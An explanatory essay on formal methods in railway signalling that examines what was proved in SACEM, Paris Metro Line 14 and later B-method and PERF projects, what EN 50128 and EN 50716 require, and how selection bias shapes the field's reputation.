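# Showcase projects and selection bias in the reputation of railway formal methods

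## Signalling software, formal proof and selection bias

Railway signalling is the equipment that keeps trains a safe distance apart and off track that is not set for them. Computers now do much of this work. A formal method describes a system in mathematical notation so that engineers can check its properties by proof or exhaustive search as well as by testing. Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, dates the use of formal methods in Paris to the end of the 1980s, when the city's transport operator, RATP, installed its first software-based train control system. Railways have since become the standard example of an industry where formal methods succeeded. Much of that reputation rests on the SACEM train protection system, Paris Metro Line 14 and the verification of data for Solid State Interlocking, a British system. How far those projects support the general claim depends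 on what their engineers proved and on how these projects, out of all the signalling work of the period, became famous.

### What the software does

Automatic train protection (ATP) supervises a train's speed. Equipment beside the line, or a control centre by radio, sends the train its speed limit and how far it may go. The on-board computer calculates a braking curve, the highest speed at each point on the track that still lets the train stop in time. If the train exceeds the curve, the computer applies the brakes. ATP therefore stops the train even if the driver, blinded by low sun, misses a red signal.

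An interlocking stops signals and points, the movable rails that send a train one way or the other at a junction, from being set in combinations that could cause a collision or derailment. When a signaller wants to bring a train into platform 2, the interlocking checks that no conflicting route is in force, moves the points, locks them and only then lets the signal clear. Another train that needs the same junction waits at red until the first has passed and the interlocking has released the track. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) traces these systems from mechanical frames in 1843 through electrical relays in 1929 to computers in 1978.

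Suppliers write a general interlocking program and adapt it to each station with configuration data, such as the track layout or a table listing the points positions each route requires and the routes that conflict with it. When a station gains a siding, an engineer edits the table and leaves the program unchanged. If the engineer omits a set of points from a row, even a faultless program will clear the signal when those points are set the wrong way. EN 50128, the European standard for railway signalling software, therefore has a separate clause for configuration data. According to AdaCore's *CENELEC EN 50128*, a guide from a programming-tool vendor, that clause requires the same degree of assurance for the data as for the program. A proof about the general program can serve every station that uses it, but someone has to check the data for each station.

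### One rule, proved

A specification states what a system must do and leaves aside how it does it. A formal specification does so in mathematical notation. Take the rule that points may not move under a train, and apply it to one set of points in one short section of track. Let *occupied* be true when a train stands in the section. Let *position* be left or right, and let *position′* be the position after the program's next step. The rule is then:

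occupied ⇒ position′ = position

The arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right". Suppose the program has a single operation, *move*, which switches the points to the other position if the section is not occupied and otherwise does nothing.

A proof obligation is a mathematical statement that must be proved for the program to count as verified. The only one here is that *move* obeys the rule. If the section is occupied, *move* does nothing, so the position stays the same and the obligation holds. If a programmer forgets the test for a train, the obligation becomes the statement that left equals right whenever the section is occupied. Nobody can prove that, and the failed proof reveals the missing test. Real signalling software has thousands of obligations. Tools generate them from the model, and a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, proves most of them without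 help.

The toy program has a flaw that the proof does not touch. A computer in an equipment room cannot know whether a train is standing on the points. It knows only what a detector on the track reports. Refinement is the way engineers get from the ideal description to something a computer can run: they replace an abstract model with a more concrete one, step by step, and prove at each step that the concrete version does nothing the abstract version forbids. In the example, a variable *detected* takes the place of *occupied*, and the engineer has to write down how the two are related:

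occupied ⇒ detected

The linking condition means that the detector reports every train that is there. The new version of *move* switches the points only when *detected* is false. The proof obligation is to show that whenever the new version moves the points, the old version would have allowed it. If *detected* is false, the linking condition makes *occupied* false as well, so the old version permits the move. The B method, the formal method most closely associated with railways, works in this way from specification down to code. Fantechi, Ferrari and Gnesi describe in *Applications of formal methods, modelling and testing strategies for safe software development* how each refinement produces its own obligations, until a tool can generate the program from the last model.

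Model checking, by contrast, automatically searches all the states of a finite model for one that breaks a stated property. The toy example has three variables with two values each, so it has 2³ = 8 states. The linking condition rules out the two in which a train is present but undetected. A model checker goes through the remaining six and every step between them, looking for a step in which the points move while the section is occupied. If the test for a train is missing, the checker prints a counterexample in which a train enters, a command arrives and the points move. Engineers like this feature a good deal because a counterexample is often easier to follow than a failed proof.

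Large models are hard to check because every extra two-valued variable doubles the number of states, so a model with a hundred such variables has more than 10³⁰ states. Fantechi and colleagues describe two main remedies. One represents huge sets of states compactly as logical formulas. The other searches only part of the space, for instance every sequence of steps up to a fixed length, which is fast but on its own can miss a violation that takes longer to develop. Even with these remedies, large interlockings have exceeded what model checkers can handle.

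Even if the proof succeeds, or the search finishes and finds nothing, the rule itself may still be wrong. As written, it lets the points move one second before a train reaches them, which would derail the train without violating the specification. Real interlockings prevent this by locking the points when they set the route, before the train arrives. A program that never moves the points also satisfies the rule, but is useless. A theorem prover will not detect either problem, because it only compares the program with the specification. Mazzanti (2020), in *Specification of formal development demonstrator*, separates the question of whether a specification captures the behaviour people want from the question of whether the program matches the specification. Engineers can work on the first question by running the specification as a simulation or by proving further properties of it, but they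 still have to think of the right properties.

The surroundings may also fail to behave as the engineers assumed. A proof may assume that the detector reports every train. If rust on the rails hides a light vehicle from the detector, the program will move the points under that vehicle while still behaving as proved. Boulanger, in *The use of formal method for developing railway safety critical software*, gives a sample safety property: the train locations that the equipment computes must agree with where the trains actually are. Software can satisfy this only under assumptions about wheels, sensors and radio messages. Ter Beek and colleagues warn that provably correct software can malfunction when such assumptions are wrong or incomplete, and they give an example from Alstom. For one of its metro control products, Alstom had used the B method to show that the software conformed to its specification.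 That did not show that the algorithm in the specification kept real trains apart, so Alstom and its partners built a separate model that related actual train positions to the software's calculations.

CENELEC, the committee that issues Europe's electrotechnical standards, published EN 50716 (*Railway Applications*, 2023) as the successor to EN 50128. Its introduction states that nobody yet knows how to prove that a safety-related program of any real complexity is free of faults, particularly faults of specification and design.

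### What the standards require

Railway engineers give each software component a safety integrity level (SIL) according to the harm its failure could do. Safety functions have four levels, of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. EN 50128, first issued in 2001, lists techniques for each stage of development and grades them by level. Suppliers must use a technique graded "mandatory". They may leave out a "highly recommended" technique if they explain in writing why they chose an alternative. The lower grades go down to "not recommended", and a supplier may still use a technique with that grade if it gives a written reason.

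Published accounts disagree about whether EN 50128 required formal methods or only recommended them. ter Beek and colleagues write that it was the first guideline of its kind to make them mandatory at the highest level. Bonvoisin, who headed the RATP division responsible for reliability and safety, writes that the standard highly recommended them at SIL 3 and 4 and did not forbid a process based entirely on tests.

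Bonvoisin is right. According to Fantechi and colleagues, the 2011 edition highly recommends formal methods at SIL 3 and 4 for specifying and designing software, and gives formal proof the same grade for verifying software and preparing configuration data. The mandatory technique at those levels is functional testing, which means running the software and comparing its outputs with the requirements. Fantechi, Ferrari and Gnesi also co-wrote the 2026 history. *On the Industrial Uptake of Formal Methods in the Railway Domain* (Basile, ter Beek and colleagues, 2018) shares several authors with that history and uses the words "highly recommended". The history itself calls the provision a recommendation in the sentence after the one that calls it mandatory. "Mandatory" looks like a slip, but it matters because a reader who trusts it will conclude that every SIL 4 signalling system in Europe has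 been formally proved.

EN 50716 keeps the recommendation and extends the rules to software on board rolling stock. In its tables, CENELEC approves two combinations of techniques for verifying software components at SIL 3 and 4. One consists of formal proof, dynamic testing and a measure of how much of the code the tests exercised. The other replaces formal proof with static analysis, which examines the code without running it. An assessor must accept either combination and may ask only whether the supplier applied it correctly. So a supplier can reach SIL 4 without proof, and a supplier that does prove its software still has to test it.

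The tables for modelling and for configuration data are just as permissive. Formal methods are one of thirteen modelling techniques, ten of which are highly recommended at SIL 4. The supplier must use at least one of those ten, and sequence diagrams alone would be enough. For configuration data, formal proof is highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4, but neither of the approved combinations includes it. A supplier can meet the requirement with tabular specifications, functional testing, checklists and design reviews. Functional testing of the data is mandatory at every level.

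CENELEC told its member committees to withdraw conflicting national standards by 30 October 2026. A notice in the Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *Railway Applications* (2024), cancels EN 50128 in Slovakia from that day. Under the new standard, suppliers and their customers still choose between proof and other techniques.

In the early 2000s, only two signalling suppliers, Alstom and Siemens, were using the B method, and European procurement law prevented RATP from insisting on it. According to Bonvoisin, RATP's tenders asked bidders to show the required safety either with B or with another method of equivalent proving capacity. Some suppliers proposed what Bonvoisin calls semi-formal approaches, which use mathematical models for automatic checks and code generation but do not include proof. RATP still wanted proofs, so it gave some of those suppliers a tool for proving finished software. Few railways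 would do this, which limits what anyone can infer about other railways from the Paris results.

### Three filters

Selection bias is the error that arises when the cases someone observes differ systematically from all the cases that exist. For example, a conductor who surveys the passengers on a train cannot learn how many people missed it, even if every answer is true, because the people who missed it are not on board to be asked.

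The same thing can happen with showcase projects, which are repeatedly cited as evidence that a method works. Selection bias affects the step from "the method worked there" to "the method works", but it casts no doubt on the proofs in such a project. Three filters reduce all railway signalling projects to the handful that outsiders have heard of, and each can distort a different conclusion.

Selection begins with adoption, because only some projects try formal methods. Fantechi and colleagues describe the work as labour-intensive and expensive, and advise engineers to isolate and verify the most crucial components. They also say the methods require specialist knowledge that many railway engineers lack, and a radical reorganisation of how a company develops software. A firm that goes ahead anyway probably has unusual staff, a demanding customer, or a compact and well-understood function to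 verify. Any of these could produce good software with or without a proof. Even a complete record of every attempt would therefore not show how well formal methods would work for a railway with an ordinary supplier and a sprawling system.

Publication removes more projects from view, because a company that finishes a proof has something to advertise, while one that abandons the attempt halfway has little reason to write a paper about it. That would make the published record too favourable, but secrecy hides successes too. Basile and colleagues surveyed 44 people who attended a 2017 conference on railway safety and formal methods, and conceded that important industrial applications might not be public and that the people working on them might stay away from the conference for confidentiality reasons. The published success rate is probably too high, but nobody can say by how much without knowing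 what happened to the unpublished projects. Who writes the papers also matters. Bonvoisin's account is well informed and specific, and it comes from a manager at the company that chose the method, paid for tools and has promoted the method ever since.

Citation narrows the field of examples further, because authors reuse those that earlier authors chose. Paris Metro Line 14 appears in the chapter by Fantechi and colleagues, the survey by Basile and colleagues, the project report by Mazzanti and the 2026 history by ter Beek and colleagues, who call it the most emblematic example. Fantechi, Ferrari and Gnesi contributed to all four, so these are not independent endorsements. The history takes an openly selective, narrative approach, concentrating on European work published in English and on two strands of research that ter Beek and colleagues consider especially influential. That is a reasonable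 way to write a history, but it means that frequent mention reflects a project's fame among specialists, which does not make the project typical.

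## Three readings of the railway record

People who know the railway record well draw different conclusions from it. Some think railways proved the value of formal methods. Others think a few showcase projects have come to represent an industry that mostly works in other ways. One can also accept the successes but argue that they came from the kind of problem, because signalling gave engineers small, stable safety programs with clear specifications. Researchers do not divide into camps over these readings. Maurice ter Beek, Alessandro Fantechi and Stefania Gnesi, who work together in Italy and have written much of the literature, have supplied material for all three.

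### Railways proved the value of formal methods

RATP takes this view most openly. In a conference tutorial, RATP (2019) gave a whole slide to the words "In formal methods we trust". Its best evidence comes from work it did after Line 14. From 2010 its own engineers applied proof to software that suppliers had already finished and tested, using a technique they call PERF (Proof Executed over a Retro-engineered Formal model).

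A translator converts the supplier's program into a mathematical model of how it runs. The engineers write down the safety requirements and their assumptions about the trains, track and equipment around the software. A proof engine then tries to show that the program can never break a requirement. If it fails, it produces a counterexample for someone to study. The supplier can keep developing software in its usual way, which suited a customer that could not insist on the B method.

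The engine combines model checking with induction. It shows that the requirement holds at the start, and that whenever it holds, the program's next step cannot break it. Together these cover runs of any length, which a search up to a fixed number of steps cannot do. However, the engine may report a failure that begins from a state the real system can never reach. In the earlier points example, this could be a state where a train is in the section but the detector misses it. An engineer has to decide whether to rule the state out, and doing so wrongly would hide a real fault.

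According to Bonvoisin, every time RATP used PERF, it revealed unsafe bugs that the validation phase had missed, early enough for engineers to fix them before the systems entered service. RATP first used it on Paris metro lines 5 and 13, which have communications-based train control (CBTC). In a CBTC system, each train reports its position by radio, and a wayside computer called a zone controller replies with how far the train may go. A first use of PERF costs about as much as conventional validation, largely because engineers must adapt the tools to the supplier's way of working. Proving that a changed version of the software is still safe then costs much less. Bonvoisin puts the overall saving in validation work at roughly 25%.

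PERF comes closer to a fair comparison than most showcase projects, because engineers tested and proved the same program. RATP also does not seem to have picked only easy cases. According to *B-PERFect*, a paper on extending the technique, the company independently assesses every safety-critical system before deploying it and uses PERF whenever possible. But Bonvoisin does not say how many times RATP had used PERF, how many bugs it found or how dangerous they were. A second team of testers might have found some of the same bugs just by checking the program again. The 25% figure comes from a footnote, which does not give the underlying numbers.

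Suppliers' version of the argument is that they kept using the B method when they could have stopped. Essamé and Dollé (2006) wrote in *B in Large-Scale Projects* that Siemens had used B for all its vital software since Line 14, "vital" being the railway term for software on which safety depends. They judged B cheaper than conventional methods over the whole process from specification to validation. In a talk with the same title, Dollé (2007) showed a map of the train control systems Siemens had built this way, including those in Hong Kong, Caracas and San Juan.

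Two of the later systems, the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport in Paris and the Canarsie line of the New York subway, needed considerably more proof than Line 14. The figures below come from Dollé's charts and from a 2009 survey of industrial projects by Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, in *Formal Methods*.

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle | Canarsie line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered service | 1998 | 2007 | 2006 |
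| Length | 8.5 km | 3.3 km | 17 km |
| Stations | 8 | 5 | 24 |
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 | about 273,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 | about 82,500 |

At Roissy, engineers had to guide the theorem prover through only 3.3% of the obligations, compared with 8.1% on Line 14. Those 3.3% came to about 1,440 proofs and took 4.6 person-months. On both projects an engineer completed a little over 300 such proofs a month, so the saving at Roissy came from better automation rather than faster engineers.

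Canarsie was harder in other ways. It was an existing line, where trains with the new equipment had to share the track with trains without it. Siemens used a tool with about 500 rewriting rules to turn abstract models into concrete ones. A rule might replace a set of trains with an array and a loop over it. The results still had to pass the refinement proofs, so a bad rule should have led to an obligation that nobody could prove. The line count for Canarsie includes lines the tool generated, so it exaggerates the growth in human effort.

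Alstom's Urbalis 400, a CBTC product, has the widest deployment. It now runs on more than 100 lines, according to the 2026 history by ter Beek and colleagues. Alstom used B to develop its zone controller software. Because the lines share a general program, they are not separate tests of the method, but they do show that software developed with B can succeed as an ordinary commercial product.

Customers have also placed repeat orders. The French company CLEARSY sells Atelier B, the main tool for the B method. Its *Formal Validation and ERTMS Simulation* (2024) lists proof work for New York City Transit, five RATP metro lines and the French national railway, SNCF. In *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro*, CLEARSY argues that the line's record "demonstrates that formal methods are not only effective but also sustainable". CLEARSY has a commercial interest in that claim, but the repeat orders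 are harder to dismiss, since RATP, at least, has had decades to judge whether the work was worth the money.

Hard figures on cost are scarce. In *Formal Methods in Industry*, ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues know of only one published cost-benefit analysis of formal methods, which concerns the protocol for handing a train over from one radio control centre to the next. The 2026 history puts the benefits at five times the cost to the infrastructure managers, with passengers' saved time as the largest item. The data came from a demonstration project, so the result is an estimate of potential rather than actual gains for railways. In 2009, Woodcock and colleagues had likewise found that most of the 62 projects in their survey, which covered all industries, had no data on relative time and cost.

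In the history, ter Beek and colleagues also attribute the railways' adoption of formal methods less to theory than to evidence that proof could catch what tests had missed, first at SACEM and then whenever a failure exposed another gap. Their recent example is from December 2019, when a high-speed train from Paris to Rennes crossed points at La Milesse at 165 km/h. The limit was 100 km/h, but the signalling system was displaying 170. French investigators traced the mistake to configuration data that had passed verification, and the evaluator responded to their recommendations by calling for formal proof tools.

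The incident is good evidence that the existing checks were too weak. Whether proof would have caught the error depends on the rules engineers would have written for the data. Thirty years after SACEM, an evaluator in the same country still had to ask for formal methods, which is awkward for anyone who thinks the case for them is settled.

### A few showcases stand in for a partial practice

ter Beek, Borälv and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Adopting Formal Methods in an Industrial Setting* that formal methods "do not pervade" the critical software industry, and that this was true of railways too, despite the success stories and the high recommendation in EN 50128. Two of the co-authors worked for Trafikverket, the Swedish transport administration. ter Beek, Fantechi and Gnesi (2025) repeated the judgement almost word for word in *Formal Methods for Industrial Critical Systems*, adding "as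 yet". All of them want railways to use more formal methods, and the 2025 paper ends by declaring that the future is bright. Their view that use is patchy therefore deserves more weight than the same remark from a sceptic.

The 2025 paper lists several obstacles. Formal methods take a long time to learn, and the standards are not clear about how to use them cost-effectively. Managers cannot see what they would gain and decide that the risk is too great. Commercial tools are mature and well supported but use closed formats, while open-source tools use open formats but offer little support. Either choice is difficult for a company that must maintain a signalling system for decades.

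In the 2026 history, ter Beek and colleagues add a cause that they know only from their own dealings with industry. When large signalling manufacturers bought smaller ones, they imposed a single development process and sometimes discarded formal methods that the smaller company had used. Both companies had been building safe products, so nobody missed the discarded methods. If this account is right, a formal method can work well and still disappear without any record in the literature.

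Complaints about slow adoption are older than Line 14. In 1996 the software engineer Robert Glass, quoted by Woodcock and colleagues, observed that academics thought everyone would end up using formal methods, while people who built software for a living thought the methods had nothing to do with their work. In a magazine roundtable, Dill and Rushby (1996) called the overall effect on mainstream software design disappointing (*Acceptance of Formal Methods*). Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020) still saw many individual success stories but no real change in how industry develops software (*Formal Methods*).

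These verdicts concern software in general, and railways could be an exception. Bowen (2025) roughly allows for this in a talk to the British Computer Society, describing formal methods as "still little used in practice" except for safety and security. The two papers that say formal methods do not pervade railways are more relevant, but "pervade" is vague. A method used in 5% of an industry's projects could fall short of it, and so could one used in 60%.

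Robin Bloomfield and Dan Craigen made a more specific criticism in a 1999 review, which Woodcock and colleagues summarise. They found significant use of formal methods in critical applications, but said that theories and tools were so immature that some successes had required "heroic" effort. They also found that research groups built tools that never reached other groups. SACEM fits the "heroic" description, since its experts included Jean-Raymond Abrial, the inventor of the B method.

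The later B projects fit this reading less well. An airport shuttle took less than five person-months of manual proof, which is not a heroic effort. Siemens supported its development teams with B experts, but Dollé's slides describe an expert as someone with one year of experience. By the mid-2000s, B had become a skill that a supplier could teach, provided it had already invested in the tools and training.

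That investment is a reason to doubt that the showcases are typical. According to Valancogne (2012), in *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software*, early use of B was mainly in rail because the difficult experience of SACEM had made an impression and because RATP, SNCF and the French transport research institute INRETS had spent heavily to turn the method into an industrial product.

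The successes are also less independent than they look. Siemens and the company it took over supplied Line 14, the Roissy shuttle and the Canarsie line, and the 2025 paper describes Canarsie as a derivative of Line 14. So three of the best-known cases show what one supplier could do with one method and growing experience. They are good evidence about Siemens, but much weaker evidence about what would happen at a supplier starting from nothing.

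People who think railways have proved the case for formal methods can point to evidence beyond B. In the 2026 history, ter Beek and colleagues report that RATP, SNCF, Alstom and Siemens now routinely use model checking on interlockings. They also report that engineers have used a single company's tool to verify interlockings for railways in Sweden, Norway, Britain, the United States and Canada. This is more than a handful of showcases, but a list of customers doesn't include the number of interlockings each railway installed without formal verification, which would settle the question.

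### The success belongs to one kind of problem

Parts of this reading appear in various papers by supporters of formal methods, who explain in passing why railway software suited the methods, but nobody has campaigned for the reading itself.

Interlockings are the clearest example. ter Beek and colleagues write in the 2025 paper that the tabular, equation-based form of interlocking logic makes it "particularly amenable" to formal verification. The software decides whether to clear a signal by evaluating an equation such as this one:

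clear = locked ∧ aligned ∧ free

The symbol ∧ means "and". The signal clears only if the interlocking has locked the route, the points are aligned and the track is free. Every variable is either true or false, and the safety requirements are just as simple to write down. For two signals that face each other across a single track, the requirement is that both are never clear at once:

¬(clear₁ ∧ clear₂)

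The symbol ¬ means "not". Few other industries can state what they most fear in one line.

Track layouts also make model checking easier. Whether two signals conflict usually depends on the points and track sections near them, so a model checker can ignore the variables for a platform at the far end of the station. According to the 2026 history, many of the simplifications that made larger interlockings manageable rely on this locality. Locality helps less at a big station, where many routes cross. The first studies, in the 1990s, covered only small networks or parts of them.

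Engineers made train protection suitable for formal methods by dividing the software. According to Dollé's account of Canarsie, Siemens used B for the functions that calculate a train's position, decide how far it may go, work out its permitted speed, check its actual speed and command the emergency brake. It did not use B for the radio link or for ordinary braking and acceleration, which it classed as non-vital. If the driver or the automatic controls brake too late, the emergency brake should still stop the train. Woodcock and colleagues report that engineers on Line 14 and at Roissy developed only about a third of the software in B.

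Some vital parts of Canarsie also fell outside the B development. Dollé lists the low-level input and output, the configuration files and the main loop, and marks the raw sensor data as vital but not in B. The 2026 history therefore slightly overstates the use of B when it describes the safety-critical software as developed entirely with B.

The main loop, a small omission from the proof, runs the proved functions again and again. Within each pass the software is sequential, meaning it finishes each calculation before starting the next. Proof is much harder when many computers act at once and their messages can arrive in any order. The part of B that engineers can translate into code allows only deterministic instructions, which always give the same result from the same starting point. Researchers later developed an extension, Event-B, for modelling whole systems whose parts interact.

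Train protection also has a safe fallback. If a computer loses track of where a train is, it can apply the brakes and wait, which an aircraft in flight cannot do. A specification can therefore require the software to stop the train whenever there is doubt, so engineers do not have to define the best action for each case.

Projects outside railways give this reading some support. Woodcock and colleagues describe how the chip maker Inmos verified a floating-point unit, the part of a processor that does arithmetic with fractions, against a published standard. The formal development finished at least three months before a parallel conventional one. Users later found two bugs, both introduced during translation or hand optimisation after the proof. In another project, the designers of Mondex, an electronic cash card, had to show that no transaction could create money. A 200-page proof by hand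 exposed a flaw in one of the card's minor protocols. Both projects had a compact program and a rule that engineers could state exactly.

Formal methods sometimes failed even on suitable problems. The avionics company Rockwell Collins tried a formal notation on a small piece of real-time software and counted the attempt as unsuccessful. Engineers found the language too complex, and the tools could check its grammar but not help with proofs. The failure seems to have come more from the immaturity that Bloomfield and Craigen complained about than from the choice of problem.

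The railway evidence also gives reason to doubt the description of the software as small and stable. Canarsie had almost three times as many proof obligations as Line 14. PERF saves the most money when software changes, which suggests that proof can pay off for programs that aren't stable. Formal methods can also be applied to distributed systems. Thales and the University of Düsseldorf, with help from CLEARSY, used Event-B to model a new way of running trains closer together without extra trackside equipment, and they ran the model in real time with actual trains. That was a field demonstration, so it is better evidence of what is possible than of what railways routinely do.

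That project also raises doubts about the clear specification. *Formal Methods in Industry*, by ter Beek and colleagues, reports that the engineers identified more than 30 issues while building the model. Bonvoisin likewise credits PERF with exposing ambiguous and imprecise requirements. Some of the clarity of railway specifications may therefore be a result of formal methods rather than a condition for using them. This objection is strong where engineers already agree on what they want but have written it down badly, and much weaker where nobody can say what safe behaviour would be.

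### What divides the readings

Hardly anyone disputes that the proofs found real faults or that the systems have run well. The disagreement is over five questions.

1. What did the proofs achieve? A train control system can run safely for decades because its software is correct, because other safeguards catch its faults, or because its engineers were unusually careful. How much credit proof deserves depends on exactly what the engineers proved and on what tests had already found.

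2. Are the published cases typical? The authors of the 2026 history know of no literature on a railway project that substantially failed in its use of formal methods, and they do not conclude that every project succeeded. Without failures to study, it is also hard to test the idea that the kind of problem made the difference, because that would mean comparing projects that worked with projects that did not.

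3. How much of the railway did the proofs cover? Bonvoisin considers safety-critical software almost mastered, but says that this is "by far, not the case for the system level". Someone who judges formal methods by the software will see a success. Someone who asks whether anyone has proved that the trains cannot collide will want to know about the sensors, the data and the operating rules.

4. How common is the practice? The claim that large railway companies use model checking routinely and the claim that formal methods do not pervade the industry can both be true. A count of formally verified systems cannot settle it without a count of all the systems that railways put into service over the same period.

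5. Does the success transfer to AI? If railways have shown that proof works for critical software in general, AI developers mainly need the will and the money to adopt it. If the success depended on rules as plain as "these two signals are never clear together", they first need a rule of that kind for an AI system. The 2026 history offers them little help. Its authors conclude that the railway experience yields no concrete suggestions for other sectors, and they do not expect large language models to run inside safety-critical railway components, because the models are not predictable enough.

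## What was proved in SACEM

Line A of the RER, the express network that links central Paris to its suburbs, was the most overloaded line in the city. Cutting the interval between trains from two and a half minutes to two would allow 30 trains an hour instead of 24 and spare Paris the cost of another line. *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems* (Chartier, 2007) describes such close spacing as incompatible with traditional signals. RATP therefore turned to computers, which had never controlled its trains before.

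In a 1993 survey of industrial projects, Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston gave a detailed account of the SACEM project, based on interviews with engineers at RATP and at GEC Alsthom, the lead supplier. GEC Alsthom built SACEM with two other French companies, Matra Transport and CSEE. SACEM is a French acronym for "driving, operation and maintenance aid system". Matra and GEC Alsthom first competed, then joined forces when their designs proved very similar.

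Serious work started in 1982, after several years of studies. By the end of 1985 the consortium had a prototype for 7 km of the line. SACEM entered service in August 1988 with the old interval between trains, and a second version cut the interval to two minutes in May 1989, which is why published accounts give both years. It then covered 20 km of track and 200 trains, and the line could carry 60,000 passengers an hour.

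### The vital coded processor

A safety computer can fail because the machine does not carry out its program correctly or because the program itself is wrong. The consortium dealt with the machine by inventing the vital coded processor, a single microprocessor that attaches a redundant code to each piece of safety data. Dollé (2007), writing in a railway magazine, gives the formula that Siemens used in its later version. With the symbols replaced by words, it is:

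check = signature + date − (2ᵏ × value mod A)

The value is an ordinary number, such as a speed, and the processor stores the check beside it. A and k are constants, and "mod A" means the remainder after division by A. The signature depends on which variable this is and which operations produced it. The date changes with every cycle of the program. So 2ᵏ × value + check always leaves the same remainder as signature + date when divided by A.

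An example with small numbers shows how this catches errors. Suppose A is 47, 2ᵏ is 64 and the date is 3, and the program has to add X (value 5, signature 11) to Y (value 4, signature 20).

- For X, 64 × 5 = 320, which leaves a remainder of 38, so the check is 11 + 3 − 38 = −24.
- For Y, 64 × 4 = 256, which leaves a remainder of 21, so the check is 20 + 3 − 21 = 2.
- For the sum, the value is 9. The processor adds the two checks and subtracts one date, so that the date does not count twice, and gets −25.

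The result should have the signature 11 + 20 = 31, so the remainder should be 31 + 3 = 34. The calculation gives 64 × 9 − 25 = 551, which does leave 34. If electrical interference turns the 9 into an 8, the remainder becomes 17. If the processor adds X to itself by mistake, the remainder is 25. If it picks up the sum from the previous cycle, when the date was 2, the remainder is 33. Chartier lists further codes that detect a jump to the wrong part of the program.

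A separate tool works out the expected signatures from the source code before the program runs. At the end of each cycle, a fail-safe hardware device compares them with the signatures the processor has produced. If they differ, the device sets every output to its most restrictive state. The same comparison detects mistakes by the compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine instructions, unless the signature tool makes a matching mistake. A wrong value goes undetected if its remainder happens to be right. With A at 47, that would happen about once in 47 random errors, but in the system Dollé describes, the odds are about one in 10¹⁴.

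The signature check cannot detect a programmer's mistake. If the specification calls for X − Y and the programmer writes X + Y, the signature tool predicts 31 from the faulty source code, the processor produces 31, and the train acts on the wrong result. A second processor running the same program would produce the same error. An independently written program might have exposed it, but SACEM relied on one program, so that program had to be correct.

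### Assertions, then a second specification

According to Craigen and colleagues, Pierre Chapront of GEC Alsthom decided to use some kind of formal reasoning. He thought that safety would require exhaustive testing and that this was impossible. Around 1980 he came across the work of the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had shown how to prove statements about a program by attaching assertions to it.

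The SACEM team wrote its software in the language Modula-2, which divides a program into procedures. For each procedure they set out to prove, engineers wrote by hand a pre-assertion, stating what must be true when the procedure starts, and a post-assertion, stating what must then be true when it ends. Two GEC Alsthom engineers, Dehbonei and Mejia (1994), in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems*, give a typical safety rule: if the train exceeds its speed limit, the emergency brake must come on. A made-up procedure for that rule could be:

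IF speed + error > limit THEN brake := TRUE END

Here *speed* is the measured speed, *actual* is the train's real speed, and *error* is the most by which *speed* can fall below *actual*. The real speed appears only in the assertions because the program has no access to it.

Pre-assertion: actual ≤ speed + error

Post-assertion: actual > limit ⇒ brake = TRUE

The proof has two cases. If speed + error is above the limit, the procedure applies the brake, so the post-assertion holds. Otherwise, speed + error is at or below the limit. By the pre-assertion, the actual speed is no higher than speed + error, so the train is not speeding and the post-assertion holds again.

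If the programmer forgets to add *error*, the engineer knows in the second case only that the measured speed is within the limit, so the proof fails there. With a limit of 80 km/h, a reading of 79 and an error of 2, the train could be doing 81 with the brake off. A tester whose simulated speedometer was always accurate would never see the problem.

Any procedure that calls a proved procedure must first establish that procedure's pre-assertion, and can then rely on its post-assertion. When engineers changed the SACEM code, they proved the altered procedures and the calls to them again. GEC Alsthom wrote a tool for the most mechanical step, substituting new values into the assertions, but the verifiers still found the work intricate. They had the code and detailed specifications, and took no part in the design.

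RATP worried that verifiers could copy errors from the code into its validation. For example, a verifier who reads the faulty procedure might write the post-assertion to match it, as "speed > limit ⇒ brake = TRUE". This would be easy to prove, but the procedure would still lack the margin. By then, the project also had three sets of proved software, and nobody knew whether they were consistent with one another.

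RATP therefore wanted to "validate the validation", as Craigen and colleagues put it. A team of ten, some of them from RATP and SNCF, wrote a new specification in the notation of the B method, starting with the most general requirements and refining them along the structure of the existing design. Engineers also worked upwards from the code, combining the assertions on individual procedures into statements about larger operations. Where these statements met the refined specification, the engineers compared the two by hand, using mathematical arguments. In the example, the new specification would require braking whenever the train was actually speeding, so the comparison would expose the copied assertion.

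Dehbonei and Mejia report that the post-assertions derived from B were "more adequate and more complete" than the originals. Some of the earlier proofs had therefore established incomplete assertions, which is a different problem from an error in the proof.

The software was verified after engineers had designed and written it in the ordinary way. Craigen and colleagues note that formal methods affected only how the team verified it. SACEM was an early use of B's notation but not of B as a way of developing software, so ter Beek and colleagues are only partly right to present it as early adoption of the B method.

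### How much the proof covered

Craigen and colleagues put the program at 15,000 lines, with 9,000 lines of verified safety-critical code and 6,000 non-critical lines. Blanc and Ordioni, two RATP engineers, give about 60,000 lines in *HLL Tutorial by RATP* (2019) and do not explain the difference. They may be counting later versions or additional software. The 9,000 verified lines are 60% of the smaller total, but would be only 15% of the larger one if it includes them. The smaller total deserves more trust because people who had worked on SACEM gave it within three years of the line reaching full capacity.

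Proof coverage looks less impressive when counted in procedures rather than lines, especially for the trackside software. Engineers formally proved 111 procedures in the on-board software, compared with 180 covered by their broadest tests, and 21 in the trackside software, compared with 167. Laurent Lugand, who managed signalling reliability at GEC Alsthom, said in the survey that the proof covered the main functions but not the highest level of the system.

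B also could not express real-time constraints, so engineers used simulation to check that each cycle of the program had its data ready before the next cycle needed it. They validated the coded processor by testing alone. Its theoretical rate of dangerous failures was calculated, and Chartier gives it as 10⁻¹² per hour, or 10⁻⁹ including the transmission between track and train.

The consortium spent 170,000 hours on the prototype and 145,000 on turning it into a commercial system. Craigen and colleagues attribute 120,000 hours to formal methods, which is 38% of the total and equals about 75 person-years at 1,600 hours a year. They break down the validation work as follows:

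| Activity | Share of validation effort |
|---|---|
| Formal proof | 32.4% |
| Functional testing | 25.9% |
| Writing the new specification | 21.6% |
| Testing individual modules | 20.1% |

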